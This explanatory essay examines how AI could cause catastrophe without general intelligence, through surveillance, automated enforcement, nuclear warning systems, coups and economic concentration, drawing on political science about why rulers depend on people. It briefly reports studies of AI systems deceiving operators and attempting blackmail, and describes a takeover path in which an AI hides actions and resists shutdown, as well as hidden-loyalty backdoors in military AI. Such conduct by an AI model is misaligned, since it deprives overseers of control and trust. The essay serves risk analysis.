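# Catastrophic AI risks that do not depend on general intelligence

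## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability of one AI system to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do, including work nobody prepared it for. Much of the writing on AI and catastrophe starts from a scenario in which someone builds such a system, it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and people cannot stop it. Other arguments do not depend on AGI. For example, a government that can match every face in a city against a file has gained a new kind of power, even if its software can do nothing else.

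These arguments support the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe even if no AI system ever becomes generally intelligent. The claim does not forecast AGI or rank the dangers, so someone can accept it while expecting AGI within two years and fearing it more than anything else. To refute it, a critic has to show that every way AI could cause a catastrophe requires a generally intelligent system at some step. Its defenders have to identify a danger that should worry someone who expects no AGI at all. A bare possibility is not enough, because almost any technology could conceivably cause a catastrophe.

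A system can lack general intelligence without being narrow. Today's software agents handle a wide range of work without handling nearly all of it, so an argument could avoid assuming AGI and still depend on broad, capable agents. The arguments about entrenched authoritarian control, automated enforcement and concentrated economic power try to meet a stricter standard by assuming only narrow systems that work.

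### Breadth, autonomy and use

Researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI, and their definitions measure different things. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems already qualify because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of the main families of definition, only those that measure task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on human psychometric tests, or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, did not support it, and economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI replaces labour. The evidence came from 2024 and 2025, so some of these results may have changed.

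*A Definition of AGI* (2025), an example of the psychometric kind, requires AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides that standard into ten cognitive domains and gave GPT-5, a leading model of the time, a score of 57%. "Nearly all the intellectual work that people can do" is a higher standard, since no single adult can do all of it. The choice of definition affects the conditional claim less than most claims in the field, because the soundness of an argument that never relies on AGI doesn't depend on how AGI is defined.

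Here, a narrow system is an AI system used for one bounded task, such as matching faces or scoring benefit claims, even if the underlying model could do more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, instead defines narrow AI by its design, as AI built for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess. The design test is hard to apply, though. For example, the report counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to several tasks.

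A harder case is an interior ministry that uses a general-purpose language model only to sort intercepted messages into "ignore", "read" and "act now". The model could as easily write software, but the ministry's use of it is narrow. That use is what matters for the conditional claim, because the ministry relies on none of the breadth that people debate when they discuss AGI. A purpose-built classifier could do the same job, though probably less well.

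A model trained on a wide range of text may sort messages better because it can recognize irony, slang and half-hidden references, so broad training can help even when the use is narrow. The example therefore shows that the danger does not require general intelligence, but not that cruder classifiers would be just as dangerous. The narrow use also depends on the deployment, which the operator can quickly change by telling the same model to draft arrest warrants. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) makes the more general point that one underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its environment and the tools its developers attach to it.

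Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also separate generality from autonomy, by which they mean the capacity to act without external direction or control. A Waymo robotaxi drives without a human driver but can do little else. A chatbot that answers one question at a time may cover every school subject without taking any action of its own. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of measures of autonomy and generality, Morris and colleagues expect higher levels of autonomy as systems progress towards AGI. That trend may well hold among advanced assistants, but narrow systems can also be autonomous, such as a speed camera that issues fines automatically.

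Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also have a scale for efficacy, their term for an agent's power to affect its surroundings. A system that only observes scores zero in every environment. The ministry's message sorter would score at or near zero. That seems right for what the software can do by itself, but it is a poor guide to what the ministry can do with it, since police officers act on the sorted messages. Measures of agency leave out the power that a passive tool gives to the person using it.

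### Why reliability makes matters worse

A reliable system does what its operator intends at a known and tolerable error rate, whether or not the operator's aim is good. Reliability is therefore part of the danger in the risks covered here, although most discussions of AI safety rightly treat it as a virtue, since a medical system that fails unpredictably can kill people. A surveillance system that flags people at random wastes police time, and dissidents soon learn to ignore it, whereas a reliable one finds them. An engineer who halves the system's error rate helps whoever operates it.

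*Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything* (Goforth, 2025) quotes a New York Times passage in which Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, argues that narrow systems are safer. Marcus notes that studies have caught generative systems deceiving their operators and attempting blackmail, and says that specialised systems such as AlphaFold and Waymo's "won't misbehave that way" because they operate within much narrower limits. He may be right, and the conditional claim is compatible with his argument, because his remedy addresses systems that disobey and doesn't stop people from using an obedient system to do harm.

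*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes hazards from models that succeed at something people do not want from hazards from models that fail at something people do want. The arguments about control, enforcement and economic power mostly concern the first kind.

Error still matters, but how much is tolerable depends on who is judging. A court might reject a system that wrongly flags one person in a hundred, while a regime that minds missing an opponent more than jailing a bystander may accept it. A system can therefore be reliable by its operator's standards and still produce very large numbers of false positives, meaning people or acts it wrongly flags.

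### How much harm counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophe means harm to millions of people or to the basic institutions of a large society. Chin sets a similar threshold for deaths, at several million, but a stricter one for institutions, requiring severe disruption to the global order. Under the first definition, a large country that loses its courts and elections has suffered a catastrophe even if its neighbours are unaffected.

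An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, for example under a dictatorship that never ends. A catastrophe can fall far short of this. Evidence that narrow systems could help a ruler harm millions is not evidence that they could keep anyone in power forever, but writers on the subject sometimes conflate the two.

### Misuse, accident and structure

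By the late 2010s, analysts commonly divided AI risks into misuse, where people use a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division covers only the last link in a causal chain. They added a structural perspective, which concerns how a technology changes people's environment and incentives.

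Their main illustration is the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, the interlocking timetables of Europe's railways forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so contributed to the outbreak and scale of the war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. If that interpretation is right, the railways contributed to the war without being misused or malfunctioning.

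An apparent accident can also have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough to brake, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest treating a risk as structural if a change in one person's behavior would not have reduced it much.

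Of these categories, only accident requires the system to do something unintended, so agentic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, fits most naturally there. The ministry's message sorter looks like misuse, at least to the people whose messages it sorts, although the officials may believe they are keeping order. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples of structural harm include monopolistic markets, which could arise if AI brings increasing returns to scale that favour large companies.

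*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that structural risks overlap with accident and misuse risks, and that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Negligence is also hard to classify. In a discussion under the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter placed negligent but unintended harms somewhere between accident and misuse. The researcher Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. This distinction is especially relevant to economic power, because a market can shift in favour of a few owners for structural reasons while those owners lobby hard to keep their advantage. The labels are more useful for examining a case than for assigning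 it to a single category.

### Where the question came from

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo posed the question in roughly its present form in a 2021 essay, *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI*. He had already written at length about misaligned AGI and now wanted to examine the concerns that remain if one stops thinking of AI systems as autonomous agents with general capabilities. He warned that the essay was very speculative, since he had seen few explorations of the subject.

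Ngo expected AI-driven addiction to become a large public health problem but not a catastrophe, and he thought normal precautions would deal with the danger of a single AI system running an essential service such as the electrical grid. He grouped the remaining risks into four questions: what makes global totalitarianism more likely, what makes conflict between great powers more likely, what makes misuse of AI more likely or more harmful, and what vulnerabilities might arise for AI systems that matter morally or for digital emulations of people. The last question, about harm to digital minds, doesn't fit well with the others, because software that emulates a whole human mind is hardly narrow. Ngo also departed from his own restriction when he discussed inequality and asked which human skills would stay valuable after AGI.

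An exchange in the comments shows how hard it is to decide which arguments belong on the list. Ngo had included a scenario by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which goals that are easy to measure gradually crowd out harder ones. Christiano replied that he had said nothing about narrowness or agency, and that the systems he had in mind understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to reach goals. Ngo then removed the section from one version of the essay.

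They also disagreed about how much Facebook's newsfeed steers the future. Ngo thought it did so weakly, towards political polarisation, without being an agent. Christiano thought it did so about as much as a toaster steers the world towards more toast. He informally accepted that "non-agentic" reasoning is not a concern, if everything able to steer the future counts as an agent. A narrow tool looks harmless on those terms only because they leave out the people using it, who can do the steering themselves.

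*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, a later article in Transformer, presents the idea to a wider audience. It addresses readers who hear that AGI is ill-defined or far away and conclude that catastrophic risk must be equally remote. The article accepts that loss of control depends on AGI but argues that many other serious risks do not. Because AI progress has been uneven, it predicts that the first society-wide dangers will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. Its main example is a malicious expert using a powerful biological model. This path differs from that of a ministry using a message sorter, and the article offers little evidence on how likely either is.

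### Where AI stands in December 2026

Supposing that AGI never arrives is a way to test whether an argument's conclusion still follows without general intelligence among its premises. As a prediction it would be rash, because AI agents are improving quickly. General-purpose agents now complete software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or longer. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects, with a median length of 11.5 hours for a human professional, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% by July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report on the index. By Anthropic's own figures, its Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model on the index, reached about 41% in November 2026. However, when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2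 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the research group Epoch AI's own work tasks, none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

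## Which paths to catastrophe need only narrow systems

A path to catastrophe is a chain of events that leads from the use of an AI system to the harm. Some paths include a step that only a broadly capable system could carry out. Chin mentions an earlier classification that sorted global catastrophic risks by the level of AI involved, from narrow to mature, and by whether people or machines act. More often, writers sort the paths by intuition, as Transformer does in a few sentences. The results may be right, but one can check them by asking what abilities each path requires.

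### A test in three steps

To test whether a path needs only narrow systems, an analyst first lists every ability the path requires, whether a machine or a person has it. The analyst then imagines the AI systems without generality or independent goals, so that each one does a single bounded task and all the aims come from people. Finally, the analyst goes through the path again and asks whether each step still happens, and why nobody corrects the problem in time.

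People can supply many of the abilities that a narrow system lacks. An intelligence agency employs planners, for example, so its software doesn't have to plan. But with enough willing and skilled people, almost any path to catastrophe would qualify, including many that involve no AI at all. A path should therefore count only if the operator could plausibly recruit the people it requires and the narrow system makes the harm larger or more likely.

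In the table, "narrow only" means that bounded tools can do all the work the path requires of AI, at the scale needed for a catastrophe. "Worse with generality" means that bounded tools could do that work, but with serious limits that a broader system would loosen. "Requires generality" means that at least one step disappears without a general system. The entries on correction are reasons a defender of the argument might give, and some are weak.

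| Path | What the AI does | What people supply | Why correction might fail | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological design tools | Predicts and designs biological molecules | Intent, materials, laboratory skill | A contagious agent spreads before vaccines arrive | Worse with generality |
| Cyberattack tools | Finds software flaws and writes code | Targets, strategy, recovery from errors | Many essential services fail before engineers can restore them | Worse with generality |
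| AI in nuclear warning and command | Sorts sensor data and tracks weapons | The decision to launch | Leaders have minutes, and nobody can recall a missile | Narrow only |
| Surveillance | Identifies people and sorts messages | Aims, police, prisons | Police find opponents before they can organise | Narrow only |
| Automated enforcement | Detects breaches and imposes penalties | Rules, and control of accounts or permits | No official is there to refuse, and appeals take too long | Narrow only |
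| Economic concentration | Automates particular tasks and sets prices | Capital, ownership, lobbying | Rivals and regulators come to depend on the owners | Worse with generality |
| Seizure of power by a small group | Replaces some soldiers and officials | A plan, and command of the machines | Too few people remain who could refuse | Worse with generality |
| Takeover by AI | Plans, hides its actions and resists shutdown | Access, probably by mistake | The system works against every attempt | Requires generality |

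### Biological, cyber and nuclear risks

Biological weapons take knowledge, materials and practical laboratory skill, and AI has so far helped mostly with the knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the experiments. In a randomised study of 153 people, novices with access to mid-2025 language models did not do significantly better at laboratory tasks, though they made modest gains on intermediate steps. In a 2026 study of computer-based biosecurity problems, novices with a language model were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. According to at least one analysis, the laboratory results understate the risk because practical skill is a smaller barrier than people assume. Specialised models have also designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs produced viable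 viruses. Nobody has published an AI design for a new human pathogen with experiments showing that it works.

A model that only designs proteins or genomes is narrow, and it is most useful to someone who already knows what to do with a design. A general chatbot can explain and troubleshoot, so it could also help people with less skill. A survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found safeguards against misuse on only 3% of 375 specialised tools. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, notes that Anthropic disclosed five cases of users who hid their countries while asking its Claude model how to enhance pathogens or toxins. Those requests don't show that the users could have done the work. A catastrophe would also require disease monitoring, vaccines and DNA-order screening to fail. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues that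 there is still time to build layered defences.

In cybersecurity, finding a flaw in a program is a narrow task, and AI does it well. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A complete attack requires more than finding flaws. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of a break-in, with people intervening only at critical decisions. When the safety report came out in February 2026, no AI was known to have carried out a real attack from start to finish, partly because systems lost track of long sequences of steps. Agents have since become much better at long software tasks, so attackers probably need to give them less direction now.

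It is less clear that cyberattacks can cause a catastrophe. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) cites the WannaCry attack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, to show what such attacks can do. But harming millions of people would probably require long, simultaneous failures of power, water or hospitals, despite engineers' efforts to restore them. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws first, and researchers don't know whether attackers or defenders gain more from it.

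Nuclear war was possible long before AI, so the argument is that AI adds to the risk. American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a US Defense Department strategy that uses AI to interpret incoming data for commanders and has nuclear command and communications as one of its five lines of effort. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI is being integrated into these systems without the frameworks to manage the consequences.

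None of this gives a machine the power to launch, and in 2024 the United States and China jointly stated that AI should not have it. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) doubts that a human decision-maker is enough. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly disbelieved a computer warning of American missiles, but an officer who trusted the computer would not have provided that protection. Keating recounts a CNN story from September 2026 in which the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. One of CNN's sources believed the mistake had almost started a war, though CNN did not explain how the analyst used AI or how the error was discovered.

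Narrow software could raise the risk of nuclear war even when it works correctly. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that AI-based intelligence could make missiles and submarines much easier to locate. A state that expects to lose its weapons has a reason to use them early. AI's overall effect on nuclear risk is uncertain, because better early warning and communication could also help to calm a crisis, as *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) acknowledges. That paper attributes the absence of nuclear use during the Cold War to "sometimes barely successful" management of a high risk, so the record is weak evidence that crises will stay manageable once the tools for managing them change.

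### Paths through political and economic power

Surveillance and automated enforcement pass the test most easily. A state already has aims, laws, police and prisons, but it usually lacks the staff to watch everyone or punish every breach. Narrow systems can do that work one task at a time. It is much harder to determine whether this makes a government impossible to remove, and the test alone is not enough to do so.

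Economic concentration is harder to classify. Software for pricing, advertising or logistics can help one company pull ahead of its rivals, and each program may be narrow. In the most dramatic forecasts, however, AI replaces most or all human labour, which comes close to assuming AGI. An argument that relies on those forecasts for the scale of concentration does not show that narrow systems are enough to cause it, even if the companies it discusses sell only narrow products today.

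A small group that wants to seize power needs help from soldiers and officials, who may refuse. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, warns that if autonomous systems replace these people, a single hacker or coup plotter could take control of a decisive share of a country's forces. The range of tasks the systems would have to handle depends on which people the plotters need to replace.

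Takeover by AI is ruled out once the test removes independent goals, because a system with no goals of its own has no reason to take over anything. Takeover would also require a wide range of abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists hiding behaviour from overseers, acting on plans in complex environments and evading other people's attempts to regain control. A system with all of these abilities could not be narrow, but it might still fall short of AGI, which could do nearly all intellectual work. Loss of control therefore probably does not depend on AGI.

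### How smaller harms could add up

The table treats each danger separately. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, asks what happens if several arrive together, a situation known as a polycrisis. In Bales's model, AI causes several distinct kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and lower wages. These harms interact, so that the total is much greater than the sum of what each would cause alone, and large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to study, in the way that NASA studies how a space mission could fail.

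The risks interact mainly by weakening society's ability to respond, so a society already harmed by them would cope worse with another cyberattack. Unemployment and inequality could turn people against the political system and leave the state less able to act. Repeated emergencies could exhaust hospitals and ministries, as Covid did in Britain at its peak. Rich people could buy protection from much of the damage and lose interest in repairing it, while disinformation could make it harder for everyone else to agree on what was wrong.

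Bales assumes a world much like the present one, in which many people and institutions share power and no single actor can ignore all the others. Change is slow enough for people to keep up, at least with the help of AI tools, and no AI agent pursues its goals insatiably and without limits. These assumptions exclude the usual takeover story but still allow for broad systems, because Bales also expects AI to match or beat people at a growing range of tasks. Narrow tools could cause most of the harms on the list, but the model is not restricted to them.

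Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also argues that smaller harms can build up to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive view of existential risk, an abrupt, large-scale event causes human extinction or a permanent decline. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, understands a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". On the accumulative view, less severe disruptions wear down society's resilience over a long period, until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. Researchers usually class these disruptions, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and misinformation, as ethical or social risks. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up.

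Both narrow and general systems could pose either decisive or accumulative risks. Kasirzadeh writes in a footnote that the decisive view would apply equally to narrow AI with extremely dangerous and uncontrollable capabilities, and general systems could also cause gradual harm. The accumulative view helps the case for narrow risks because no single system has to be powerful enough to do all the damage.

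### From many harms to a permanent one

Even if harms interact, the result may be far from existential. Suppose two harms would each cost a country 1% of its income separately, but together they cost it 5%. The interaction has more than doubled the damage, but the country is still nowhere near collapse.

Harms can also interact in ways that make things better. Bales accepts that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, which could prevent other harms, but sets such cases aside to study how things could go badly. That is a reasonable way to show that a disaster is possible, but it gives very little evidence of how likely the disaster is.

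The comparison with climate change has a similar weakness. Carbon dioxide builds up because much of it stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, whereas institutions can recover between shocks. Social damage accumulates only if it happens faster than people repair it. Kasirzadeh suggests using historical trends and expert judgement, among other methods, to estimate the threshold at which social risks become critical, but does not give an estimate. Without one, it is hard to tell a society approaching collapse from one that only has many serious problems.

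Bales describes three routes from a polycrisis to an existential catastrophe, dropping the earlier assumption that nobody dominates the world. In one, a few people, companies or states gain extreme power and keep it. In another, competition pushes people to hand most important decisions to AI systems, which serve narrow interests or pursue poor measures of what people want. The third is a takeover by power-seeking AI, which a weakened society would be less able to resist.

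The takeover route requires general intelligence. The route through delegated decisions is much less convincing without it, because making most of a society's central decisions is much more than one bounded task, although a large collection of narrow systems might come close to doing it. Extreme concentration of power remains possible with only narrow systems, because surveillance and autonomous weapons could support it while doing only what their operators want.

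That remaining route has to explain how harms that first weaken the state eventually leave somebody with a very strong one. Bales replies in a footnote that AI might weaken some states while strengthening others, or that weakness might come first and open the way for an authoritarian coup. Both are possible, but each is an extra step that needs its own evidence. The new rulers would then have to stay in power for a very long time, and the polycrisis does little to explain how they would do so.

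### Why correction would have to fail

Concentrated power is not by itself a catastrophe. Companies lose monopolies, governments lose elections and dictators die, and a sceptic can fairly ask why people who owe their power to AI would not lose it too. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally that each step in a catastrophic scenario needs separate support. In their main example, a hazard has real effects, the effects spread, intervention fails, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and recovery fails. They apply the same standard to a gradual loss of human influence. People who delegate decisions to machines may keep the right to overrule them and the means to replace them, so delegation alone does not show that humanity has permanently lost control.

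It is easy to overestimate the likelihood of long chains like this. For example, if each of five steps had a 70% chance of following the one before, the whole sequence would have only a 17% chance of being completed. But the later steps could be much more likely if whatever causes the harm also disables the response. This is the best reason to take the political paths seriously, because a ruler who controls the police and the courts also controls much of what would normally correct an abuse.

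Paths to catastrophe also differ in how much time people have to respond. A single failure to respond within minutes of a nuclear launch, or within months of the release of a contagious agent, could be enough for a catastrophe. An authoritarian government has to defeat its opponents repeatedly, perhaps for decades. That gives them more chances to stop it, but the government learns from each attempt and prepares for the next.

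Torges argues that commanders have good reason to adopt safeguards that keep hackers out of their systems, because those safeguards protect their own control. But they tend to resist safeguards that let other people block their orders, such as a rule that more than one party must approve the use of force. Since commanders usually have to agree to such a rule before it takes effect, safeguards against their own abuse may never be adopted.

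A complete argument therefore has to cover much more than the technology. Someone who thinks the interior ministry's message sorter could lead to catastrophe would have to show that it works well enough for the ministry's purposes, that officers act on what it finds, and that the resulting harm is large enough to count as a catastrophe. They would also have to explain why nothing else would prevent the catastrophe, including officers who refuse orders, judges, voters, protesters, rivals inside the government, foreign pressure and the death of the leader. At least some of these explanations have to involve the sorter, because otherwise the ministry would have succeeded without it. To claim an existential catastrophe, they would also have to show that correction keeps failing across most of the world and that no later generation could undo the result.

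## Why rulers need other people, and which of them machines can replace

Entrenched authoritarian control is rule that the governed cannot remove and that has defences against the usual causes of a regime's fall. One usual cause is that the ruler's own people stop obeying. Soldiers refuse to shoot, clerks lose files, and generals change sides. The argument that narrow AI could entrench a ruler starts from this weakness and has four premises:

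1. A ruler depends on the work and obedience of many people.
2. That dependence restrains the ruler, and sometimes brings the ruler down.
3. Narrow systems can replace enough of those people to remove the restraint.
4. Nothing else restores it.

A ruler needs machines to replace only those people who might refuse to cooperate and who would be hard to replace with other people.

### What rulers get from the people they rule

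In the sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked how one man with only two eyes and two hands can dominate millions. He answered in the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that the man's subjects supply the rest, including the eyes that spy on them. He also described a hierarchy in which five or six people influence the tyrant directly, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand more hold posts under the six hundred.

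The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned this idea into a theory of resistance in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). Rulers get labour, skills, money and the ability to punish from other people's cooperation, so people can weaken a ruler by withdrawing it. One objection is that a ruler may not need the cooperation of the people he oppresses. A government funded by oil can ignore a strike by schoolteachers, and a persecuted minority gains little by refusing to work for a ruler who wants it gone. A ruler's dependence on others protects people only if he needs them or someone they can influence.

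Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), defines more exactly whom a ruler needs. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is those members whose support keeps the leader in power. In a dictatorship, the coalition may consist of a few officers, party bosses and relatives.

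A simplified version of the model shows why a small coalition tends to be loyal. Suppose a ruler spends R on private rewards for a coalition of W people, so each gets R/W. A member who defects to a challenger may not get a place in the next coalition. If the challenger picks W people at random from a selectorate of S, the defector's chance of a place is W/S and the expected reward is R/S. With $100 million to share, a coalition of 1,000 and a selectorate of 100,000, a loyal member gets $100,000 and a defector can expect $1,000. If machines cut the coalition to 100, a loyal member gets $1 million, while a defector can still expect $1,000. Or the ruler can keep paying each member $100,000 and save $90 million.

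### How dictators lose power

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders, people the dictators had relied on, removed 205 of them, or 68%, in coups. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. But people who command soldiers carry out most coups, so the count is weak evidence of whether clerks and informers restrain dictators.

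Mass protest has become a bigger danger to dictators since the Cold War. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that the Arab Spring was part of this trend, and that changes in Western foreign policy helped make coups rarer. Gleditsch, Olar and Radean propose in *Going, going, gone?* that protests threaten leaders directly, because people who don't comply are difficult to govern, and indirectly, because members of the ruling coalition become more likely to defect.

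Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for the violent ones, and they did much better when members of the security forces defected. Success may partly explain the defections, since soldiers have good reason to change sides when a campaign is already winning. Chenoweth later found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had fallen to about one in three in the 2010s, so rulers were getting better at surviving protest before most of them had much AI.

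Two confrontations in 1989 show what people can and cannot achieve by refusing to serve a ruler. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany. The authorities had assembled around 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and many marchers expected shooting. Some militiamen stayed away. The acting local party chief asked Berlin for orders, got no clear answer in time and told his forces to hold back. The Berlin Wall fell a month later.

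Crowds in Beijing that spring stopped the troops who first tried to enter the city under martial law, and Xu Qinxian, the general commanding the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his soldiers in. The leadership removed him, brought in units from other parts of the country and tried again. On the night of 3 June the army, including the 38th under another commander, shot its way to Tiananmen Square, killing hundreds of people and perhaps thousands.

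People refused in both cities, but China's leaders were determined and had other soldiers to call on. In East Germany even the top leaders hesitated, and the government could not count on Soviet troops. Refusal stops a determined ruler only when there are no more replacements, and machines could provide more. They would have made little difference in Leipzig unless someone had been willing to give the order.

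Data on how dictators fall also omit rulers who held back, such as one who never orders a massacre because he expects his officers to refuse. Dependence on other people may therefore restrain rulers more than the data show, though how much more is hard to measure.

### From informers to oil workers

The journalist John Koehler estimated that the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, had one full-time officer for every 166 citizens, or one spy for every 66 citizens when regular informers are included. At that rate, a city of a million would need about 15,000 spies, roughly 6,000 officers and 9,000 informers.

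Suppose instead that software reads residents' messages, tracks their phones and matches their faces, and flags one resident in a thousand each day. If an officer takes an hour to check each alert, 1,000 alerts keep 125 officers busy for an eight-hour shift. Ten times as many alerts would take 1,250 officers. Even with several hundred technicians and supervisors, the total is a small fraction of 15,000. The saving depends on the assumed alert rate, and a system that flagged one resident in eight each day would eliminate it.

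The comparison overstates how much the software can replace, because most informers were ordinary people who reported part-time. Informers could also join a church group and set its members against one another, which a camera can't do. Informing also made them complicit, which gave them a reason to fear the regime's fall. With automated monitoring, people still have to decide whom to look for, check the alerts, question suspects and guard prisoners. Better monitoring alone would not have saved East Germany either. The Stasi knew a great deal about the Leipzig protests, but the government did not act on that knowledge.

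Censorship is mostly sorting, so narrow systems are well suited to it. Someone still has to decide what to forbid and update the list as events and slang change, but a small office can do that.

Police officers are harder to replace. Cameras can take over much of the search for wanted people, but no narrow machine can arrest someone who resists. Police hiring in China suggests that surveillance AI changes which staff a force wants. Surveillance can also reduce the number of officers a ruler needs. Picking up twenty organisers at home takes a few dozen officers, whereas East Germany assembled thousands to face the crowd in Leipzig.

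Much official work consists of routine cases, such as tax returns, benefit claims and permits, which narrow systems can score. A clerk who dislikes an order can deliberately lose a file or warn a neighbour, but a scoring program will do neither. Governors, judges and ministers deal with problems that nobody has defined in advance, so a system that could replace them would need something close to general intelligence.

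Automation makes a ruler more dependent on engineers, who have to install and repair the systems and adapt them when opponents learn to avoid them. There are far fewer engineers than informers, so a ruler can pay them well and watch them closely, but they are hard to replace at short notice.

Producers are the hardest group for narrow AI to replace. It can run parts of a refinery or a port, but an economy also needs millions of people in very different jobs. Replacing producers is more plausible in a state that gets most of its income from oil or minerals. In the autumn of 1978 Iranian oil workers, a small part of the country's workforce, went on strike and cut off much of the income that paid for the shah's government, and the shah left the country in January 1979. A ruler with a more automated oil industry would have fewer such workers to fear.

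### What is left of the coup scenarios

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a country. It assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. The report describes three dangers:

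- **A loyal workforce.** Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them alone.
- **Secret loyalties.** The head of an AI company orders AI engineers to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation passes it on, until the armed forces buy systems that secretly serve that person.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup, hack the army's machines or build weapons in secret.

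Forethought says all three depend on AI far more advanced than anything available in April 2025, when the report came out. Some of the argument still applies to narrow systems. Whoever holds the control codes for a simple armed drone can control it, so a ruler with the codes can count on such machines to follow orders for the tasks they can do. Forethought also points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so even a partly automated army could be dangerous.

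One proposed safeguard works less well with narrow systems. Forethought wants military AI to follow the law and sometimes refuse an order, but a drone that can only recognise and attack targets cannot judge whether the attack is part of a coup. A broader system could be safer in this respect.

With narrow AI, secret loyalties would be limited to hidden overrides in ordinary software. A programmer can write one without advanced AI, but the programmer then knows about it and may tell others. Exclusive access would lose most of its importance because a narrow system cannot offer superhuman strategy, though a small group could still have sole control of a surveillance network or a powerful hacking tool. Forethought also warns that a new ruler could make strikes useless by replacing the workforce with machines, but narrow systems are very unlikely to be able to replace the workforce.

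Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discusses a similar danger in "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay he published on his blog in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). His four tools of AI-enabled autocracy are fully autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic decision-making. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei rejects mass surveillance and propaganda by democracies against their own citizens but finds autonomous weapons and strategic decision-making harder to judge. He considers the same tools legitimate against foreign autocracies, The Decoder reports. Amodei has an interest in the subject, since Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract, and critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition.

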